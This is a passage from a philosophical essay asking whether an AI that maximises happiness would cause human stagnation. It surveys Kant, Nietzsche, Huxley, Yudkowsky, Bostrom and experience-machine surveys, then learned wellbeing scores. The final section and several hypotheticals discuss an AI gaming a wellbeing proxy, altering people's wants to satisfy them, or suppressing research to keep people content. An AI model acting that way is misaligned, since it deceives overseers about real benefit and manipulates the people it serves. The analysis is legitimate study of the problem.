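Desire theories based on present or global wants do not imply that Martin's life goes badly. Theories that add up satisfied wants do, but for the same reason they imply that the addict's life goes well. If the standard is what Martin would want when fully informed, his life goes badly only if his contentment depends on ignorance. Sumner has no objection to the life of a man who is content by nature. If a machine has made the man content, Sumner can say only that the contentment proves nothing about how well his life is going.

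## Arguments over human striving when machines can do the work

Premise 4 of the stagnation argument, that human striving drives progress, was hard to doubt while only humans made progress. Philosophers argued instead about whether people strive only because they are discontented, and whether progress is worth having if it makes nobody happier. Now that machines can do research, the premise itself is in question.

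### Shepherds, last men and a Controller

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), credited civilisation mostly to discontent. He thought people have an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way and expects the others to resist. Vanity, greed and love of power drive them out of their laziness, because each wants a high rank among neighbours he can neither stand nor leave. Kant compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight and tall because each has to reach past the others for light. Kant believed that shepherds living in perfect harmony and contentment would never discover their talents, and that their lives would be worth hardly more than those of their sheep.

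Kant remarked that Nature seems to have cared more about human self-esteem than human well-being, and he did not claim that rivalry makes people happier. He found it strange that generation after generation should labour on a building that only the last will live in. But he thought one lifetime was too short to develop human reason fully, so he looked for that development in the species. On this view, progress has a value that does not depend on the happiness it brings.

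This conclusion rests on Kant's assumption that Nature does nothing in vain, so that unused talents would defeat its purpose. Someone who doesn't believe in such a purpose can say that the shepherds are doing well. Kant's remaining claim is that rivalry causes people to develop their talents, but he had no evidence from actual shepherds. Rivalry is also a narrower cause than discontent. A cellist may practise because the music interests her, not to beat a rival, and the philosopher David Pearce has proposed that gradients of bliss could motivate people as well as pain does. If people can be motivated in either of these ways, an AI could remove envy and misery without ending development.

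Friedrich Nietzsche made contentment look contemptible in the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). The prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", who has left the places where life is hard and believes he has discovered happiness. Last men still work, but only to pass the time, and they take care that it doesn't tire them. They quarrel but soon make up, since quarrelling is bad for the stomach. None of them wants to rule, obey, or be rich, because all of these are too much trouble. Zarathustra expects the crowd to be disgusted, but they shout for him to turn them into last men.

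A hedonist can side with the crowd in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* that asks to become the last men. Nietzsche does not try to show that the last men are badly off, and he gives no argument for his contempt. His portrait is more useful as a description of gentle stagnation. These people are clever, busy and sociable, and nobody has altered their brains, but they have stopped attempting anything difficult.

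In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the world state conditions its citizens from before birth and supplies them with soma, a pleasant drug. The Controller Mustapha Mond explains to three dissidents what the state gave up for happiness. He says that nobody can write another *Othello*, because tragedies need social instability, and he compares science to a cookery book to which nobody may add a recipe without the head cook's permission. Mond admits that *Othello* is better than the entertainments that replaced it, and he sometimes misses the physics he gave up to look after other people's happiness.

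In *Brave New World*, Mond restricts science because any discovery might upset a stable society. His Inventions Office has thousands of plans for saving labour, which he refuses to use. Although the novel is famous as a picture of contentment leading to stagnation, contentment has not ended curiosity there. Mond still has work to censor, and curious people keep turning up and being sent to islands by the state. An AI that maximised contentment could have the same motive for restricting science, since a discovery that overturns a cherished belief may make many people unhappy. It could then cause stagnation even if premise 3 were false and contented people went on exploring.

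Mond also claims that idleness makes workers miserable. He says the state once put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, and the only results were unrest and more soma use. Huxley made up this experiment, so it is evidence only of what he found plausible. If the claim were true, a competent happiness maximiser would keep people occupied, as Mond does by keeping a third of the population working the land.

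### Fun theory

Between 2007 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about what would make life worth living in a future without hardship, a subject he called fun theory. His *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted to find things out, not just feel that he had. A hedonist would answer that this shows what Yudkowsky wants, which may not be what is best for him.

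In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that machines do all the work and people play computer games. But games take effort too, so people get a program to help with the difficult parts, then a better one, until they are staring at a screen showing that they have won. Yudkowsky concludes that a long life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve. He does not think all goals are like this. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cancer cure should buy one from an alien for thirty dollars if she can, because the patients matter more than her research. A runner, however, wants to win with her own legs against real opponents, so a button that made her win would not give her what she wants.

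Much progress has come from people trying to escape hunger, cold and disease. If Yudkowsky is right, those efforts resemble cancer research, and nobody has grounds to complain merely because a machine makes them unnecessary. The loss in premise 5 would then have to come from pursuits that resemble the race.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. He uses "boredom" to mean a distaste for activities that no longer teach us anything. He thinks we should not get bored of breathing, which makes everything else possible, or of learning in general, since there is always something different to learn. In activities between these extremes, people want a steady supply of novelty. Evolution may have given us this desire because exploring was useful to our ancestors, but Yudkowsky thinks we now value novelty for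 its own sake, just as people enjoy sex while using contraception.

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes an example he found disturbing from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Egan's character Peer has a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was equally absorbed in mathematics and proved several important new results. Peer works hard and loves what he does, so if the table legs are a poor way to spend his life, the reason can't be a lack of effort or satisfaction. Yudkowsky would answer that Peer has stopped learning.

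The first reader to comment on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years, and that when they want something new, such as a car, they want it for status. Another pointed out that some people play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and would gain nothing from a more complicated game. These are fair objections to fun theory, which is built largely on the tastes of someone who loves research. The theory gives good reasons not to impose monotony on people who would hate it, but it is less convincing as an account of what everyone needs.

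### A world with nothing left to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if advanced AI turned out well. He distinguishes two ways human effort might become redundant. In the shallow version, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have practical reasons to exercise, study, shop and bring up their children. In the deep version, even these reasons disappear. A drug keeps people fit, a change to the brain lets them speak French, and a program that predicts their taste picks a better sofa than they would.

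The boatbuilder from the previous section could cope with shallow redundancy. He would lose his customers, but he could still build boats to stay fit and calm his nerves. Under deep redundancy, a machine could make him fit and calm with less trouble, so he would need a reason to build boats other than its benefits to him.

Bostrom thinks people would still have reasons to strive when machines can do the work. They could do things for their own sake, or take on goals that by their nature require personal effort, such as keeping a promise to build a boat by hand. They could also keep up traditions and commitments to one another that a machine cannot fulfil on their behalf. He also values pleasure highly, and thinks a life full of it would already have a lot of value. People in his deep utopia may be very active, but only their own wishes and customs require it.

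The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that people whose machines can do all the work would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there. Once machines can supply everything, every obstacle is unnecessary, so building a house by hand becomes a game, as does working out a scientific result that a computer could look up.

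Chess offers some support for this. People went on playing after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and they now train with programs that no human can beat. But chess players never expected to produce anything beyond the game. Suits himself was uneasy about extending the idea to the whole of life. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that a life of games is not worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and finally ban the computers.

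The perfectionist philosopher Thomas Hurka has defended games by arguing that doing something difficult is good in itself, though he thinks it is better still when the activity also produces something valuable. A reader of *High Challenge* noticed a related difference while playing an online game. The designers treat a startlingly efficient method as cheating and remove it, whereas outside games it would be an invention. So games could keep individuals striving while humanity as a whole achieved very little.

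In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that people would lose opportunities for achievement if machines did their work. An achievement requires a worthwhile result that a person brought about through her own skill and effort. If a program makes a diagnosis and a doctor approves it, the patient may do better, but the doctor has less to be proud of. They call this an achievement gap, the counterpart of the responsibility gap that opens when a machine causes harm and no person is clearly to blame.

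In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher considered two responses. People could merge with their technology to keep up with it, or they could leave the practical work to machines and devote themselves to games and other projects of their own. He preferred the second, partly because the first would prolong the competitive pressures that make working life unpleasant.

His argument also implies that an AI can cause this kind of loss without aiming at happiness. An achievement gap opens wherever a machine does the skilled part of the work, whether its goal is human contentment, company profits or obedience to instructions. A happiness maximiser would also remove people's wish to close the gap.

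### Would machines carry progress on?

A happiness maximiser would have good reasons to pursue science. Medicine prevents suffering, energy allows more people to live well, and a contented population still needs protection from asteroids. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* lists better technology and more resources among the things an intelligent agent would seek in pursuit of almost any final goal.

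Such a machine would treat research as an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it controls 100 units of resources and each produces one unit of happiness a year. Moving 10 units to research for a year means losing 10 units of happiness. If the research makes all 100 units 1% more productive from then on, it adds one unit of happiness a year and makes up the loss in ten years. A machine that plans for millennia would go ahead. If a later project requires the same resources but improves productivity by only 0.0001%, making up the loss takes 100,000 years.

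Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* predicts this pattern for a machine that maximises paperclips. The machine does a great deal of research at first, but as discoveries become rarer and less useful, it spends more and more of its resources repeating the best method it has found. A happiness maximiser would follow the same course, so progress would continue for a long time and then taper off. Its research would also be selective. It would study the chemistry of mood before Etruscan history, and it would study Etruscan history only if somebody enjoyed reading about it.

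Machines can already carry some research forward. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that an AI system had settled a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, and that human experts had worked through and understood the proof. A month later, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had resolved the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The proofs are strong evidence that mathematics can advance without human effort at every step. But people had posed both problems and wanted the answers, so the proofs are weaker evidence about what machines would investigate for people who had stopped asking questions.

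Premise 4, then, is true of the past but doubtful as a forecast. A civilisation with capable machines could keep gaining knowledge after its people had stopped striving, at least while the knowledge was useful for the machines' goal. This answers the fear that civilisation as a whole would stagnate, but the people themselves still would. Kant held that human beings should enjoy only the happiness and perfection they have created through their own reason. If a machine proved theorems for his shepherds, their talents would remain undeveloped.

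Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, names three things people could lose by taking a lesser role in discovery: the habits of character that come from a dedicated search for truth, clear human responsibility for how knowledge is used, and an understanding of how science fits into society. A machine that reliably served people's interests might make up for the last two, but it could not make up for the first, because a person develops these habits only by doing the searching. Boyd also cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who worries that AI is turning people from collaborators into supplicants who receive answers they had no part in finding.

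Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* defends giving up some skills. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, yet mathematicians are better at mathematics than ever because they can skip tedious work and tackle harder problems. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which involved more cases than anyone could check by hand. This defence works as long as there are harder problems for people to move on to. Mathematicians freed from arithmetic could spend their time on proofs, but AI systems now produce proofs as well. People might next specialise in choosing which questions are worth asking, and how long that would last depends on how good machines become at it.

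### Purpose after success

During 2026 several writers considered whether people would have a purpose if AI development went well. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet responds to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gervet observes that most hopeful visions of AI tacitly assume humans will stay in charge, which he increasingly regards as wishful thinking. He asks what role humanity will still have if AI drives most of science, technology and the economy.

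Harvey Lederman, writing in Life & Letters (2026), thinks the role of discoverer is most at risk. He grew up believing that one way for a life to go well was to figure something out, and he already felt that geographical discovery was over. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Robert Falcon Scott, who had abandoned his motor sledges and hauled his supplies by hand, arrived a month later and was devastated to see Amundsen's flag. Despite his effort, he had lost the chance to be first. If machines had already found everything, every human explorer would be in Scott's position. People still ski to the Pole for the challenge, which makes it a game in Suits's sense. Whether that is enough for them probably depends on whether they wanted a hard journey or a discovery.

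In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), Teslo argues that technology leaders misunderstand why people fear AI. They promise cures, but people are afraid of losing agency, status and a place in society. Teslo has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble aim, but she would not accept a vague promise of it in return for a permanent downgrade to most people's lives. She cites polling in which Americans prefer well-paid jobs to income support as a response to AI. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, since people may want jobs partly because they don't trust a government to keep supporting them. Yudkowsky's alien offers a simpler deal than the one Teslo rejects, because his buyer gets the cure for thirty dollars and gives up nothing else.

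David Chapman, in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026), takes the opposite view. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster.) He thinks people find meaning only in the present and that hope for the future distracts them from it, so they might be better off if superintelligent AI left them with nothing to hope for. He also thinks only a minority find work meaningful, while many others enjoy the company of colleagues but find the work tedious. A much improved version of village life could give them that company without the tedious work.

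Chapman is probably right that people who defend work as a source of meaning tend to have interesting jobs. He anticipates the objection that village life seems constricted and repetitive. Kant would have objected more strongly, because a village of contented people who enjoy one another's company closely resembles his Arcadia. He and Chapman disagree more about value than about facts. Chapman thinks a good day in the village is worth having whether or not it leads to anything.

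In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier accepts the prediction that people will be left with relationships once machines do everything else, and it alarms her. She writes that before industrialisation, few people thought work in itself could be dignified or meaningful, and people defined themselves by their place in a dense social world. One of her case studies is the eighteenth-century aristocracy, whose members were usually rich enough not to work.

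Aristocrats also test Kant's argument, because they had little need to struggle for a living but plenty of rivalry over rank. One of them, Henry Cavendish, used his leisure to measure the density of the Earth, although many others spent theirs on cards and hunting. Freedom from need evidently doesn't rule out discovery. But Cavendish was still curious, and an AI that removed unmet wants might remove curiosity too.

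A common reply to all these worries is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) examines this reply with attention to the transition. Even if the reply is true in the long run and later generations never miss the old professions, it may be little comfort to someone who has trained for twenty years in a profession that machines are taking over.

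### Rest and sufficiency

Another response is that people don't need to keep striving or making progress. Humm (2026), in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*, argues that this century's ambition should be to maximise prosperity instead of growth. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill similarly welcomed the prospect of an economy that had stopped growing. He disliked the trampling and elbowing of commercial life, and he expected people to have more room for moral and intellectual improvement once they thought less about getting ahead. Kant, by contrast, thought competition helped people develop, as trees grow straight by competing for light.

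In *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948), the philosopher Josef Pieper objected to treating rest as a means of recovering for the next day's work. He understood leisure as a calm, receptive state of mind in which people can contemplate and celebrate the world, and he held that work is for the sake of leisure. If he is right, a person sitting quietly in a garden may be doing something as valuable as building a boat.

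These views count against any version of premise 5 on which people are worse off whenever they stop achieving things, but they give little support to a happiness-maximising AI. Someone who believes in having enough would not build a machine to produce ever more of anything, even happiness. Mill also expected people in his stationary economy to go on improving their minds, and Pieper's contemplation requires an active interest in the world. A person at rest can return to the cello when she feels like it, but if the machine has removed her wish to play, she will never feel like it again, even though she might sit just as peacefully.

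## Surveys on whether people would choose happiness alone

Many philosophers reject hedonism because they expect most people to refuse a lifetime of happiness if it comes from a machine. If people would give up happiness to keep something else, that other thing may be part of wellbeing, which would make premise 5 of the stagnation argument easier to defend. For more than thirty years, philosophers mostly guessed at what people would choose. Researchers have since surveyed students and paid online participants, and the share who choose the machine has ranged from under 10% to 87%, depending on how the scenario describes each life.

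### Nozick's two machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate a woman's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. In the tank, she would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so she would not have to stay outside to look after them.

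Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine removes some distractions. The choice is whether to plug in for the rest of one's life, without breaks. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, users forget that they plugged in, and a random device supplies uncertainty for anyone who likes surprises. Nozick also ruled out comparisons with terrible lives, such as one of torture. He wanted to know whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, or tied for best, as it would be if only feelings mattered.

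Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. His last objection was that the machine confines its users to a world that other people have made up. He also imagined a transformation machine that would first make the user brave or kind, and a result machine that would produce in the world whatever the user would have achieved. What disturbed him most about such devices was "their living of our lives for us". An AI that cures cancer and proves theorems while people watch is similar to a result machine.

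In 1974 Nozick concluded that people care about something besides their experiences. In 1989 he made the stronger claim that connection to reality is important whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it is important. Surveys can test the first claim, but they cannot directly test the second, since a majority could want something that does them no good.

### People who are already in the machine

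If people refuse to enter the experience machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave if they learn they are already inside. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tested it on undergraduates in a paper published in 2010. In his scenario, which Ross (2022) quotes at length in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a Mr. Smith comes to your door and tells you that somebody has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and he will remove your memory of the conversation.

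De Brigard wrote three versions of the reversed question and gave each to 24 students, according to Dan Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of the students chose to return to real life when the story gave no details of it, 13% when it meant a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the result of reversing Nozick's question, without mentioning the prison. This omission makes the reversal look more powerful than it was, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison.

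De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the current state of affairs "status quo bias". William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by offering people the same options, sometimes describing one of them as the current arrangement. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of these scenarios in two experiments, each with just over 300 Americans. It found strong support for the bias in choices about a budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, but not in a choice of car colour.

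Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a simpler demonstration in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 10% swapped. If only the students' tastes had mattered, about half should have swapped, because about half would have been given the item they liked less. One common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and someone considering Nozick's machine stands to lose her whole present life.

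The case against hedonism depends on why people refuse. The usual argument is that most people prefer reality, and that the best explanation is that reality is good for them. Status quo bias, a preference for the familiar, is a rival explanation. When Weijers later tested Nozick's own scenario, 84% of students preferred reality. If a preference for reality were the only motive, about 84% of De Brigard's students should have left the machine, compared with about 16% if a preference for the familiar were the only motive. Among those who knew nothing about their real life, 54% left, which suggests that both motives were at work.

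The comparison is rough, because the two groups of students differed and 54% of 24 is only 13 people. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anything from about a third to nearly three-quarters. In De Brigard's follow-up, Mr. Smith adds that life outside is not at all like the life you have experienced so far, and 59% stayed in the machine. That result is consistent with both status quo bias and sensible caution. Xiao and her co-authors review several reasons why keeping to the familiar can be rational, including the burden of changing and uncertainty about the alternative.

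De Brigard (2025) restates the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion to the possible motives and pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. A simulated setting can give these people much of what they want, but the friends they make there are real, whereas the user of Nozick's machine is alone.

### What a stranger should do

A fair test would make neither reality nor the machine the status quo. To design one, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (the 84% already mentioned) preferred reality.

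About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that getting out every two years would be depressing, which is itself a hedonistic reason to refuse. Weijers also thought that 10% had overactive imaginations. Some of these students had called the machine scary or unnatural, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly objects that its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

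Weijers then changed the story in stages. Removing irrelevant factors made the machine 16 percentage points more popular, and asking about a stranger instead of the student's own life added another 12. In the last stage, he told students that the stranger, Boris, had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed nearly all his best experiences in the machine. This added another 12 points. Of the 77 students who read the final version, 55% thought Boris should choose the machine.

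In all these rewritten versions, the machine is far more enjoyable than reality, and its users still feel that they strive for goals and sometimes grieve. In an earlier round of the survey, users really made their own decisions, and 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. When Weijers changed the text so that users only seemed to make their own decisions, 55% chose it, as noted above. This is one of the few comparisons that bear on whether people value real striving or only the feeling of it, but the difference is too small, for samples of this size, to show that the students cared whether the decisions were real.

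In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers answer more carefully than laypeople by giving both groups several versions of the experience machine thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers contradicted themselves only slightly less often. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored the terms of the story or added to them, including one philosopher who objected that a girlfriend would be sad.

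Research on other moral judgements supports the same conclusion. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a study that tested whether irrelevant features of presentation swayed people's judgements of five scenarios. By a lenient statistical test, they swayed laypeople in four scenarios and moral philosophers in three. Philosophers' long agreement that nobody should plug into the experience machine is therefore little evidence beyond students' answers, especially as many philosophers had learned the answer from textbooks.

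### Friends, family and a pill

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine in De Brigard's story means losing everyone you know, because your friends and family were part of the program. Someone who stays for their sake need not be irrational or indifferent to reality. Smith also surveyed a broader group than students. In his version, which put more emphasis on having to start life anew, 71% preferred the machine.

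In 2018 Weijers reported two online surveys of Americans that tried to measure the effect of relationships. The first story offers a permanent place in a machine where life is vastly more enjoyable and free of health problems, and which includes improved versions of the user's favourite people, though none of them is real. Asked to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what would be best for themselves, 42% of 140 respondents said they should accept. The second story adds that all the respondent's family and friends have moved into their own machines and will never be in contact again. Of 101 respondents, 68% said they should accept.

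The 26-point difference suggests that much of what people value in reality is other people's company. It also suggests how a happiness-maximising AI might win over people who refused at first. If most of a woman's friends became so happy with the AI that they stopped calling her, she would have much less reason to keep refusing.

Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers to the first survey. Those who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept the machine. He warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. The link with depression still makes sense, since an unhappy person has more to gain.

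Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's scenario. When they replaced the machine with a pill, 53% accepted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a different question, because the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive. People who take it stay in contact with the world and lose only the match between their feelings and their circumstances.

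That difference makes the pill more relevant to stagnation. Martin, sitting in his garden, sees real flowers and talks to real neighbours, so the usual complaint about the experience machine does not apply to him. The narrow majority for the pill suggests that many people do not strongly object to unearned happiness. But a boatbuilder might accept the pill expecting to keep all his ambitions and enjoy his work more. We could not infer from his answer whether he would take a pill that removed his wish to build boats.

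### Two equally happy lives

According to Stevenson's *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, hedonists were claiming by 2018 that the surveys had disproved any widespread preference for reality. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) had already given reasons to doubt this. De Brigard's reversal makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias remains but now favours staying in. Weijers avoided that problem but gave Boris a much more pleasant life in the machine than outside it. People who chose the machine for him may have believed that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure is better.

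Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and it fits De Brigard's figures well. Support for the machine fell from 87% when the alternative was prison to 50% when it was life in Monaco, as one would expect if people care about both pleasure and reality.

Rowland separated the two by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Seventy-three, or 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Judging by their written explanations, seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

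A convinced hedonist would say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but Rowland did not offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two answers offered. This is a fairly good reply, though some respondents might have found the third answer attractive had it been offered.

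A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a choice between equally happy lives can reveal a very weak preference for reality but cannot measure how strong the preference is. A woman who is 95% sure that only happiness matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses no happiness and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Nozick's original question was a better test in this respect, because choosing reality meant giving up happiness. However, most of Rowland's respondents did explain that reality matters in itself, so they were probably not just hedging.

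Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral approval also affects such comparisons. In a typical pair of lives, one woman makes real scientific discoveries and the other only seems to. The first woman's discoveries help other people, so readers may call her life better without meaning that it is better for her. Moral approval may also influence anyone who feels that Martin should be doing something useful.

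The surveys suggest that most people place some value on reality, but that many would trade it for enough pleasure. This is evidence against the idea that people want only happiness, but weaker evidence against hedonism as a theory of what is good for them. Most people want to be rich, but that doesn't mean someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The surveys give more support to desire theories, but those theories also imply that the minority who want the machine would be better off inside it.

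### Jobs, sleep and interesting lives

Some surveys ask about choices closer to everyday life. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six.

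People's choices matched what they expected to make them happier in 83% of cases. Where the two differed over these jobs, people tended to choose the one that paid more, although they expected to be happier with the one that allowed more sleep. Across the scenarios, people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain choices that expected happiness did not. So people seem to aim mostly, but not only, at happiness in such decisions. It is less clear whether the other things they aim at are good for them, since someone who gives up sleep for status may be choosing badly.

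Contentment seems especially likely to exclude what the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi calls a psychologically rich life, one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), he and his colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would ideally want a happy life, a meaningful life or a psychologically rich one. Roughly 7% to 17% chose the rich life, depending on the country. The team also asked Americans and Koreans what they most regretted. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said that undoing the event would have made their lives psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

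These figures support Yudkowsky's claim that some people value novelty for its own sake, but also the readers who told him that most people care about it less than he does. Most people would presumably like both happiness and novelty, and someone who puts happiness first may still want an interesting life. A machine that gave everyone a calm, unchanging life would still fail a minority by their own standards, even if it pleased the rest.

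### Pure pleasure for everyone

Nozick's machine is an odd test of hedonism because it offers much besides pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that its users have a rich life of experiences and may even be able to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy inside. If most people in a survey choose such a machine, this does not show that most would choose happiness alone, or even contentment, since they may choose it because they expect adventures.

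Inglis proposed a Universal Pure Pleasure Machine instead. Every sentient being is plugged into it and feels a constant high, like that of heroin, with no simulated world. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. This suggests that very few people are attracted to pleasure alone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the result disproves hedonism. People may have imagined that the machine would be boring, although the story rules that out, or they may have been disgusted by the idea of everyone being drugged. Asking about a future for all sentient beings may also prompt a moral judgement rather than one about wellbeing. A respondent could think that everyone in the machine would have an excellent life and still believe that humanity ought to do something else.

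Even so, of these surveys, Inglis's comes closest to the outcome that the stagnation argument warns of, because it concerns a future for everyone in which nobody strives for anything. But the machine also takes away friendship, perception and thought, so the 5.3% does not show which loss people mind. Weijers and Rowland told respondents to ignore any effect on society, which makes sense for judging what would be best for Boris but leaves out progress. To find out whether people would mind stagnation in itself, researchers would have to describe two real societies, equally happy and with equally good friendships, where people still attempt difficult things in only one.

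## Mathematical models of maximising a proxy for wellbeing

According to premise 2 of the stagnation argument, changing people's wants or feelings takes fewer resources than helping them. No existing machine is powerful enough to test this directly, but researchers have proved theorems about simplified machines and run experiments in which language models maximise an imperfect score. Maximising such a score can fail in three main ways. The score may leave out something that matters, the system may raise the measurement without improving what it stands for, or the system may change the person whose satisfaction it is measuring.

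### Teaching a machine to score wellbeing

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a scoring function built from people's comparisons of everyday situations. Paid online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the view of a typical American. For example, biting into an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above biting into a detergent pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000.

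A language model then learned to give each scenario *s* a score W(*s*). For every pair in which people ranked *s*₁ above *s*₂, training reduced this quantity:

loss = −log σ(W(*s*₁) − W(*s*₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If the model gives both scenarios the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the more pleasant scenario scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore pushes the scores apart until their order matches people's rankings as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the loss, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

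The best model ordered 82% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67% of a harder set, where guessing would get 50%. Another model made some absurd mistakes. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 but winning $101,000 at 14.9, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident. It also scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7.

The AI Safety Book chapter *Happiness* quotes this model's scores for a trolley problem, in which a train is heading for three people and pulling a lever would send it towards one person instead. Pulling the lever scores −4.6 and not pulling it scores −7.9. The chapter concludes that pulling the lever increases wellbeing, but the scores are not enough to support this. The workers had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, so the model may only have learned that pulling the lever is less unpleasant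 for the person standing next to it.

The chapter also describes an "artificial conscience" for AI systems that have some other goal. Such a system estimates a value Q for each action it could take. A separate model predicts the wellbeing W that would result, and if W is below a threshold τ, the system subtracts a penalty γ:

adjusted Q = Q − γ if W < τ, and otherwise Q

In the chapter's example, which is a real incident, a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger. If this action scores −6, the threshold is −5 and the penalty is large, the system will choose a different challenge. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested an artificial conscience in 25 text-based adventure games, using a model of commonsense morality to judge actions. The conscience steered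 the agents towards moral behaviour without making them worse at the games.

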